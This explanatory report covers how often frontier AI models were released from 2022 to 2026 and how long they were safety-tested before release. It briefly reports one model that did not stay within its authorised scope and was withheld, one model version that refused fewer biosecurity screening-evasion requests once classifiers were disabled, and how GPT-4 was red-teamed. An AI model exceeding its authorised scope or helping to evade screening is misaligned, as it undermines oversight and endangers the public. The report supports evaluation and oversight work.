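# How often frontier AI models were released and how long they were tested first, 2022–2026

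## What counts as a release and what counts as testing time

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Before a release, the developer's staff run safety and capability tests, and outside organisations often run their own. This is called pre-deployment testing. Testers look for dangerous skills, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse.

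The release interval is the number of days between one release and the next. Testing time is, loosely, how long anyone had to examine a model before its release. There is no standard way to count either. The six months reported for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cover the developer's own work on the model, while the week or two that outside testers report for recent models covers their access. The gap between these figures therefore mixes a real change with a difference in what was measured.

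### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a model by adjusting a neural network on a very large body of text and other data until it predicts that data well. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers then post-train it on example answers, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains to post-training, and lists among the year's main developments that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder. Because of post-training, a model keeps changing until late in its development. This complicates counting the days of testing, because testers work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in training, which may differ from the model that customers get.

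Internal testing usually has two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Staff start with capability assessments, which check whether the model crosses a threshold the company set in advance, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, and mitigation assessments then check whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A late capability result therefore leaves less time to test the safeguards. OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, went through both stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

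Employees often use a model well before customers do, and this internal deployment now has its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before OpenAI offered it more widely to staff as a coding agent. Some safety tests therefore have to be finished before internal use begins, and the public release date doesn't show how long they took.

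External evaluators also do some of the testing. METR tests how far AI agents can work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests knowledge and skills that bear on biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do similar work for their governments. The Frontier Model Forum says external evaluators can check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In the Forum's report, which describes what member companies do or have considered doing, developers choose when and how deeply to involve evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explained that no law required developers to use external evaluators as of early autumn 2026.

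Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that the last stretch is a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again, which ends in a decision on whether to release. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. A model that is tested but never released has no release date, so every series that counts backwards from release leaves it out and includes only models that passed.

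### Fixing the release date

A release is the day a model first becomes available to paying customers or the public. Staged launches complicate this date. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, only some cybersecurity customers got GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Other paying customers were to follow, and free users were not included. The release date is still 3 September, but most of OpenAI's customers had to wait longer. For GPT-5.6, earlier in 2026, OpenAI published one system card for a limited preview and another for the wider launch. Counting the preview as the release gives a shorter testing time.

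Deciding which models to count is harder still. Just over a year passed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which looks like the earlier pace of one flagship a year. In between, OpenAI shipped several point releases (upgrades within a generation), including GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and then GPT-5.6. In August it updated GPT-5.6 without changing the version number and published a short safety paper on the update. Counting generations, version numbers or every documented change therefore gives three different intervals for the same company and year.

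Counting system cards does not give a clear number of releases either, because one card can cover several products. On 22 September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card as an appendix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models in one post, and it makes more sense to count them as one release event than as two releases zero days apart.

### The clocks behind "testing time"

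The longest measure of testing time runs from the end of training to release. It includes post-training, internal and external testing, product work and any days when the model sat waiting. GPT-4's six months is closest to this. This measure shows how long the developer had the model before release, but its starting point is vague because post-training continues after the main training run ends, and outsiders can rarely date the end of either.

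The access-to-release lead runs from an evaluator's first access to the release. Anyone can compute it if both dates are public. It tends to overstate testing time, since the evaluator may lose access early or have to report before the company makes its release decision. The access window covers only the days on which the evaluator could use the model. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model later that month. That window is seven days by subtraction, eight counting both end dates, or six counting only weekdays.

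Working time means the days that an evaluator spent testing. It can be shorter than the access window, because evaluators need to set up their tools, wait for fixes and work on other models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), collects the published dates for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July and OpenAI released the model four weeks later, on 7 August, but METR described its evaluation as taking three weeks. For o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, the same list has two figures, 15 days from the system card and three weeks from METR's own report. These may refer to different periods, or to the same period rounded differently.

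Another measure is the time between the evaluator's receipt of the final version and the release. This is the one to use for judging whether anybody outside the company tested the version customers got. It can conflict with the other measures, because an evaluator who starts early gets more time but with a less final model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for longer evaluations but concedes that a model may change a good deal over 20 business days, the minimum that the EU Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

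Person-hours measure effort rather than elapsed time. Two testers working for 20 days and eight testers working for five both put in 40 person-days. Charnock and colleagues assume a constant team size, so that longer access always means more expert hours. This makes access rules easier to compare, but evaluators do not generally keep staffing constant from one model to the next, and few publish their hours. More effort also cannot fully replace calendar time. Eight people can run a fixed set of benchmarks faster than two can, but they cannot retest a fix before the developer has made it. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find mostly obvious vulnerabilities, because there is rarely time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun failures.

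How much evaluators can learn in a person-hour also depends on their access to the model, so a week of black-box testing is not equivalent to a week of white-box testing. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it, which Charnock and colleagues expect to reveal capabilities that prompting misses.

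Some figures measure how much notice evaluators got, and notice may come before access to the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days of notice before a release. Some figures are in business days. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days and disclosed that it got "4 business days (6 calendar days)", so the same period could be reported as either four or six days.

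### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

One evaluator, SecureBio, published enough dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) to calculate most of these testing times for a single model. The weekdays come from the calendar, and Bloomberg confirms that the launch fell on a Tuesday. The day counts in the table exclude the starting day and include the day of release.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Calendar days to release | Weekdays to release |
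|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio gets access | Monday 26 October | 22 | 16 |
| SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | Friday 30 October | 18 | 12 |
| OpenAI supplies updated launch-candidate configurations | Friday 6 November | 11 | 7 |
| SecureBio delivers its final report | Friday 13 November | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Tuesday 17 November | 0 | 0 |

Veterans Day, a US federal holiday, fell on Wednesday 11 November. Excluding it from the business days gives counts of 15, 11 and 6 for the top three rows.

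The access-to-release lead is 22 days. OpenAI received the first warning, in SecureBio's preliminary findings, 18 days before release. The updated configurations came 11 days before release, and OpenAI had the finished report for four days, including a weekend. SecureBio's working time was at most the 18 days from access to the final report, or 15 weekdays counting both ends. It could have been less because SecureBio reported dates, not hours, and the team may have done less in the week between its preliminary findings and the new configurations. All of these periods are shorter than 20 business days.

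SecureBio used the time to run knowledge benchmarks, tasks in which the model works as an agent over many steps, and a test of which questions the model refuses. Virologists also probed the model manually. One of the agent tasks, Advanced Screening Evasion, tests whether a model can get a dangerous order past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also uses separate classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused every request on this task, while the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused 2.1% of them.

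SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the failure was in the backup layer. SecureBio still rated it the most consequential finding, reasoning that attackers can sometimes bypass classifiers and that OpenAI can disable them for trusted customers. The preliminary report came at the end of the first working week, which counts in favour of short tests. But the fix and retest took the following two weeks, so an evaluator whose access ended on 30 October could not have confirmed that the repair worked.

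Testing time also depends on what changed between versions. SecureBio describes its variants as the same underlying checkpoint under different safeguard configurations. The testers therefore had essentially the launch model from 26 October, and it is fair to count 22 days for testing what the model knows about biology. Only 11 days should count for testing how the updated safeguards behaved.

All of this describes one evaluator. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes results from Sequitur Research on biology and from UK AISI and the security firm Irregular on cyber attacks, and each had its own testing dates. Sequitur reported large improvements in biology, while SecureBio reported a mix of gains and losses, so how long one evaluator had does not show what another would have found with different tests.

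### Where the figures come from

System cards are developers' own accounts of their models, usually published on release day. They are the best evidence for which outside groups tested a model, and sometimes the only place where an access date appears. But the developer decides what to include, and many cards name an evaluator without giving the length of its access. Cards also change after publication, so a citation needs the date of the version. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in September 2026, and one revision corrected health-benchmark scores from a misconfigured test. Mowshowitz noticed a change of wording in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day.

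Evaluators' own reports are the strongest source for access windows and working time, because the people who did the work wrote them. SecureBio follows published principles that build on AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations that includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Evaluators depend on the companies for access, however. METR has disclosed, in a passage that NPR quoted, that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* closes by thanking OpenAI's team for the opportunity. This dependence is more of a worry for their conclusions than for their dates, which the developer could easily contradict. A larger limit is that evaluators cannot see when training ended or what the company's staff tested. Their reports can also appear late. SecureBio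 published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the release.

Press reports based on unnamed staff are often the only evidence of internal schedules. They can get the direction of a change right but be too vague to measure it, since a source who remembers "days" or "months" may not specify the model, the starting point or who did the testing. Such a figure is worth recording with those limits noted, and it becomes more credible if several people confirm it independently or a dated document later agrees. Reporting like NPR's is easier to use because its sources are named and the SecureBio figure can be traced to a public disclosure.

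The last kind of source is the compilation, and Chen's list is the most convenient one. Chen says that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the research and that he spot-checked and corrected the result. He tells readers to go to the original sources for verified information. He also warns that the list leaves out models with no published duration, and that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, shows why checking the sources matters. In it, a sentence about two evaluators getting less than a week is attributed to "Stein et al.", but the same sentence is the first footnote in the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which has no author named Stein. Two papers may share the wording, but a drafting error seems likelier. The paper also gives two different figures for the same model,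 less than a week in that footnote and one week in the main text. Any figure from a compilation therefore needs to be checked against its primary source before it goes into a series, and if no primary source can be found, the figure is only a lead for further research.

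## How often new models came out, from GPT-3 to December 2026

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, between 33 and 34 months later. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives this interval as 29 months and treats it as typical of the field's old pace of one flagship model every few years. The paper may have used the interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by mistake, which was 29 months.

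OpenAI also released models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, including GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT ran on when it came out in November 2022. The 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 separate two numbered generations, so comparing them with the weeks between recent point releases exaggerates the change. Still, releases of any kind were rare before 2023. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) lists 223 releases from ten labs between June 2018 and July 2026, only eight of them from before 2023.

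### Counts of the whole industry

Segreto and Keenable both counted releases across the industry up to mid-2026 and found that they became more frequent. Segreto listed 67 flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot. He checked the dates against company announcements and a public timeline, and counted a family of models launched on the same day as one release. On 1 September 2026, Keenable's software extracted 223 releases from a public list, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker. Keenable does not review such reports, but its intervals are consistent with its counts. For 2023, it reports an interval of 17.4 days, which is 365 days divided by 21 releases.

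| | Segreto | Keenable |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | 7 | 10 |
| What counts | Flagship text and reasoning models | All public frontier language models |
| 2023 | 38 days (8 releases) | 17.4 days (21 releases) |
| 2024 | 29 days (12 releases) | 6.6 days (55 releases) |
| 2025 | 14 days (24 releases) | 4.3 days (84 releases) |
| 2026 | 8 days (23 releases to 16 July) | 3.9 days (55 releases to 31 July) |

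The last Keenable interval is 212 days divided by 55 releases. The other figures are the sources' own.

The two counts differ in level mainly because they include different labs and models. Keenable includes the French lab Mistral, which Segreto leaves out and which accounts for 32 of the 223 releases. Keenable also counts 63 OpenAI releases, at least 55 of them since the start of 2023. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which covers five labs and tries to exclude point releases and minor checkpoints, counts 11 OpenAI releases over nearly the same period, from the start of 2023 to June 2026. Even this stricter rule is hard to apply, since SwiftAlerts' examples of major models include two point releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

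The choice between median and average seems to matter less, at least for 2026, when Segreto's median is 7 days and his average is 8. Both series fall substantially between 2023 and 2026, but the largest drop is in 2024 in Keenable's figures and in 2025 in Segreto's.

### More labs or faster labs?

The average time between model releases across the industry can shrink because more labs are releasing models, even if no lab speeds up. This is the composition effect. If each lab releases a model every 60 days, two labs together release one every 30 days on average, and six labs release one every 10 days. In general, release rates add up, so the combined interval for labs with intervals G₁, G₂ and so on is 1 / (1/G₁ + 1/G₂ + …).

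Segreto's figures for individual labs suggest he is wrong to call the industry trend "largely a composition effect". By his count, Anthropic released a model every 116 days on average in 2024, every 55 in 2025 and every 29 in 2026 to July. His figures for OpenAI are 103, 52 and 35. By the formula above, the two labs together released a model every 55, 27 and 16 days, and he gives 29, 14 and 8 for all seven labs. The two leaders therefore supplied about half of the releases in each period. Their share would have fallen if newcomers had driven the change.

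Holding the set of labs fixed gives a similar result. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a dated list of models with scores, which runs to 13 August 2026. That list, combined with later dates from the sources described below, shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models on 18 days in 2024, 28 days in 2025 and 33 days in the first eleven months of 2026 (counting each company's days separately). The average gap between their releases fell from 20 days to 13 and then to 10. The composition effect explains why the industry figure is 8 days when no single lab comes close to that, but it explains little of the fall in the gap since 2024.

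### Intervals for each developer

Segreto's averages for single labs are based on few releases. Anthropic's 116 days for 2024 is the average of two intervals, from Claude 3 (4 March) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) and from then to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October). OpenAI's 103 days fits the releases of GPT-4o in May, o1-preview in September and o1 in December. Averaging within a calendar year also leaves out the interval that spans New Year. For Anthropic in 2026, that interval was the 73 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and including it raises the average from 29 days to 36.

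The tables below apply one rule to six developers. They use Epoch AI's list up to mid-August 2026. From late August to 8 October they use DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a software company's running log of model launches. For November they use TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its dates from the vendors' pages.

The first table lists top models. A model qualifies if, at release, it beat its developer's previous best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or came within one point of it. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. This rule avoids arguments over which product names count as flagships, and it includes a cheaper model, such as one from Google's Flash line, when that was the company's best. The ECI list has no scores for autumn 2026, so for that period the table uses models that the developer or DemandSphere placed at the top of the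 company's range.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo update (9 Apr), GPT-4o (13 May), GPT-4o update (6 Aug), o1-preview and o1-mini (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | o3 (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) |
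| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), Claude 3.5 Sonnet update (22 Oct) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (14 May), Gemini 1.5 Pro update (24 Sep), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (30 Sep, limited at first), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |
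| Meta | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark (8 Apr), Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), 1.2 (5 Aug), 1.3 (2 Sep) |
| xAI | Grok-2 update (12 Dec) | Grok 3 (9 Apr), Grok 4 (9 Jul) | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), 4.5 (8 Jul), 4.6 (12 Aug), 4.7 (21 Sep) |
| DeepSeek | V2 (7 May), V3 (26 Dec) | R1 (20 Jan), R1 update (28 May), V3.2-Exp (29 Sep), V3.2 (1 Dec) | V4-Pro (24 Apr), V4 Flash update (31 Jul), V4-Pro update (13 Aug), V4.1 Flash (10 Sep) |

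The second table gives the average interval between these dates, and the same average for all models in the same sources, including small and open ones. Each figure is the number of days in the period divided by the number of days on which the developer released something. For 2026 the period ends on 30 November for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and on 8 October for Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

| Developer | Top models, 2024 | Top models, 2025 | Top models, 2026 | All models, 2024 | All models, 2025 | All models, 2026 |
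|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 73 | 61 | 56 | 46 | 37 | 33 |
| Anthropic | 122 | 73 | 42 | 92 | 61 | 28 |
| Google | 122 | 73 | 48 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| Meta | 183 | 365 | 70 | 92 | 365 | 70 |
| xAI | 366 | 183 | 70 | 366 | 122 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 183 | 91 | 70 | 122 | 73 | 70 |

Anthropic sped up most clearly. Its all-model intervals of 92, 61 and 28 days are close to Segreto's, and its top-model intervals also fall steadily. OpenAI was already releasing something every six or seven weeks in 2024, counting every model, and has moved only slightly closer to monthly releases since. Segreto's interval for OpenAI halves between 2024 and 2025 because it leaves out the 2024 updates to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Two of OpenAI's six top models in 2025, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were also versions of existing models that use more computation on each answer.

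Segreto found a longer interval between Google's releases in 2026 than in 2025. When he stopped counting in mid-July, Google had released something on only four days that year, an average of one every 49 days, compared with one every 30 days in 2025. But Google had seven more release days by 18 November, which brought the 2026 average back to one every 30 days.

SwiftAlerts and Segreto both overlook Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026. SwiftAlerts lists no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, and in July 2026 Segreto still put the gap at "fifteen months and counting". Epoch AI scores Muse Spark at 152.6, about 20 points above the best Llama 4 model. By the middle of July Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.1. Adding the two models would raise Segreto's 2026 count from 23 releases to 25 and barely change his 8-day interval between releases. It matters much more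 for Meta's own record, because the company went a year without a release and then made four in five months.

These figures are minimums, because none of the sources lists every release. For example, Epoch AI's list lacks Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in 2025. Adding them would shorten the interval between top models that year from 183 days to 122 for xAI and from 91 to 73 for DeepSeek.

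Some dates are also debatable. Epoch AI often dates a model from the day developers could build on it, which can be later than its first launch. ChatGPT subscribers could use o1 from 5 December 2024, twelve days before the date in the table, and paying users of X could use Grok 3 from 17 February 2025, seven weeks before. The averages depend only on the number of releases in each year, so these differences affect them only when they move a launch into another year. Epoch AI dates the first version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 2024, for example, but OpenAI launched it in November 2023, so the 2024 column excludes it.

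### Generations, point releases and smaller models

People often describe the change as a move from yearly flagships to near-monthly releases. Whether that is right depends on which releases they mean.

New generations, the ones that get a new whole number, never became monthly. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's generations were four months apart in 2023, then eight, then about fifteen, and Claude Fable 5 came nearly thirteen months after the first Claude 4 models. Google has released a new Gemini generation about once a year. Meta's intervals lengthened from five months between the first two Llamas to twelve months between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. These developers ended up releasing a new generation about once a year, which is slower than most of them were in 2023 but faster than OpenAI was.

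Point releases account for most of the acceleration. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI shipped six upgrades within one generation, one every eight weeks. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 in about six months. The typical interval between top models, including point releases, was about four months at Anthropic and Google in 2024 and six to eight weeks at the three largest US developers in 2026. OpenAI slowed in late 2026, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. According to press reports, it dropped a planned GPT-6.1 Astra in between.

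Segreto projects that, if the trend continues, the industry will release one new frontier model a day by 2029, and that individual labs will reach that rate later, Anthropic in 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. But he notes that the interval between releases recently fell partly because labs stopped holding improvements back for an annual flagship, a change each lab can make only once. Further halvings would need another cause, such as faster training. OpenAI's figures fit this caution, since its all-model interval fell by only about four days between 2025 and 2026.

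"Near-monthly" is accurate only if smaller models are counted. On that basis, Anthropic released a model every 28 days in 2026, Google every 30 and OpenAI every 33. Four of Anthropic's twelve release days were for models below its top range, including Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, on 7 October. These releases matter to customers, and each may need some safety testing, but most do not extend what the company's best model can do. On the same measure, OpenAI was already releasing a model every 46 days in 2024, so the starting pace was not yearly either.

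Limited previews and restricted versions also make releases harder to count. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and selected partners used it to find software bugs before the public had access, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Since then the company has sold the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Counting both forms would count the same model twice. Using the preview as the release date would make a new capability appear to arrive weeks or months earlier.

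Google also released Gemini 4 Argon in stages, offering it to vetted cybersecurity defenders from 30 September, with paying customers to follow. Gemini 4 Carbon came six weeks later and was open to developers, businesses and consumers, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). OpenAI staged its launches too. DemandSphere dates the general availability of GPT-6 Astra to 8 September, five days after the first customers got it. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 reached ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's coding tool and its developer interface on 17 November. It reached the ordinary ChatGPT chat window on 23 November, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese news digest. The same digest mentions Grok 4.8, which is not in the tables because some xAI users were still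 testing it.

The rule for counting previews can change the release rate considerably, as DemandSphere's list shows. DemandSphere began giving restricted versions their own entries in early September 2026. Its list grew from 100 models on 29 August to 121 on 8 October, about one new entry every two days, and by then covered 23 companies. In the same 40 days, the six developers in the top-model table made eight releases, one every five days.

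### How often the lead changed

A stricter measure counts only the days on which a new model became the best available from any developer. The table below applies this measure to Epoch AI's list and shows how many days each model remained the best.

| Year | Models that took the lead, with days in front |
|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (352) |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (40), GPT-4 Turbo update (34), GPT-4o (38), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), o1-mini (96), o1 (104) |
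| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (16), o3 (55), o3-pro (58), GPT-5 (61), GPT-5 Pro (42), Gemini 3 Pro (23), GPT-5.2 Pro (56) |
| 2026 to 13 August | GPT-5.3 Codex (28), GPT-5.4 Pro (49), GPT-5.5 Pro (47), Claude Fable 5 (65 and still leading) |

Epoch AI gave a matching account in July 2026, writing that GPT-4 had led for roughly a year and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The table shows the same 17 changes, and a median of 48 days for the leads that began and ended in that period.

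The lead began changing much more often early in 2024. It changed once in 2023, when GPT-4 arrived, then every 61 days on average in 2024, every 52 days in 2025 and every 56 days in 2026 up to mid-August. Meanwhile, releases kept getting more frequent. The six developers had 26 release days in 2024, and the lead changed on six of them. It changed on seven of 37 release days in 2025 and on four of 29 in 2026 up to mid-August. A growing share of releases filled out a product range or caught up with a rival without taking the lead.

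Nine of the 17 changes passed the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI overtook its own model, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. The Decoder takes the shorter leads as a sign of fiercer competition, which is therefore partly right. All of the leaders came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the growing number of labs has had no direct effect on this series.

The trend depends on which index is used. Keenable also counted record-setting models, using the temperature2 index, and averaged the last five intervals between records. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same calculation on Epoch AI's list gives 58, 48 and 41 days. The temperature2 series would suggest that releases sped up suddenly and then slowed somewhat, while Epoch AI's would suggest a slow, steady acceleration. Each average covers only five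 intervals, so a few closely spaced launches can change it a lot.

The leads are often too narrow to be sure of. In 2025 and 2026 each new leader improved on the last by about two points on average, while Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single models are typically several points wide. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, Epoch AI had it one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. It was 0.3 points behind in the table with Epoch AI's July post and 0.8 points ahead in the data from 1 September, so whether this counts as a lead change depends on which version of the data is used.

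Epoch AI's list stops before the autumn launches, and later scores may not be comparable because the institute announced a new statistical method for the index on 4 November. A 17 November report included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released that month, as the two models at the top of the index. The lead therefore changed at least once more, which brings the 2026 total to at least five. If Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and the two November models each took the lead on release, the total is eight, or about one change every six weeks.

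## 2022–2023: GPT-4's six months and the first outside tests

People who argue that safety testing has become shorter usually start from GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 after what it called six months of safety work. Most of the evidence is in two documents OpenAI published with the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) deals mainly with what the model could do, and the *GPT-4 System Card* covers its risks and safeguards. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method from the technical report, citing competition and safety. Nearly every date in GPT-4's timeline therefore comes from the company, and outsiders cannot check it against a training record.

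### Dating the six months

OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but did not give the day. It released the model 195 to 225 days later, or about six and a half to seven and a half months.

The model kept changing during that time because OpenAI fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. The feedback included material from users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched only in November 2022. "Finished training" must therefore mean the end of pre-training, and the version customers got in March was at least three months newer than the August version.

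Four OpenAI descriptions of the following months all include changing GPT-4 as well as testing it. The launch announcement, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, mentions six months spent "iteratively aligning" the model. On its product page, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned. *Our approach to AI safety* gives "more than 6 months" of work across the organisation after training finished. In the system card, the six months cover "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and a footnote adds that some work, such as safety tests on earlier checkpoints, began sooner.

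Early readers of the system card quoted the same sentence with "eight months" in place of six. The current version thanks an engineer for a finding about DALL-E 3, an image generator released in autumn 2023, so OpenAI must have edited the card after the launch. Even counting from 1 August, the period to 14 March is less than eight months. The longer figure may come from counting both August and March as full months, or it may include the work on earlier checkpoints that the footnote now mentions separately.

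The table sets these figures beside two others that the rest of the timeline supplies. Day counts exclude the starting day.

| What the figure covers | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work after pre-training | August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
| OpenAI's safety work, in its own words | Not stated | Release | "Six months"; eight in an early text of the card |
| Pre-training to first public preview, in Microsoft's Bing | August 2022 | 7 February 2023 | 160 to 190 days |
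| OpenAI's own adversarial test of the launch version | 10 March 2023 | Release | 4 days |

OpenAI wrote that it waited six months to release GPT-4 partly because it feared a race in which developers would lower their safety standards. It also hired forecasters to estimate how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect such a race. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI reported the forecast and released the model without the extra delay. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 195 to 225 days it needed for tests and how many it added because of this fear.

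### What OpenAI did with the time

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4, a practice known as red-teaming. It eventually worked with more than 50, from fields such as biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and health care. They tested an early version trained to follow instructions but with few safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI left out the raw pre-trained model because the experts had found it hard to use. Testing went in rounds, starting from a guess about where the risks were highest. The testers probed those areas, OpenAI added safeguards, and the testers tried again.

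OpenAI did not say when each of the 50 experts started or how many hours they worked. In his list of testing windows, miclchen notes that recruiting began about seven months before launch but the length of access is unknown. Each expert therefore had access for at most about seven months, and someone who joined in February for a single round would also count among the 50.

In one test described in the system card, weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. Its answers were often too vague to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. In another test, a tester connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical catalogue and a program that plans syntheses. The combined system started from a leukaemia drug, chosen because it was harmless,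 and found similar compounds that the tester could buy. Tests like this take longer than a set of exam questions because somebody has to build the tools first.

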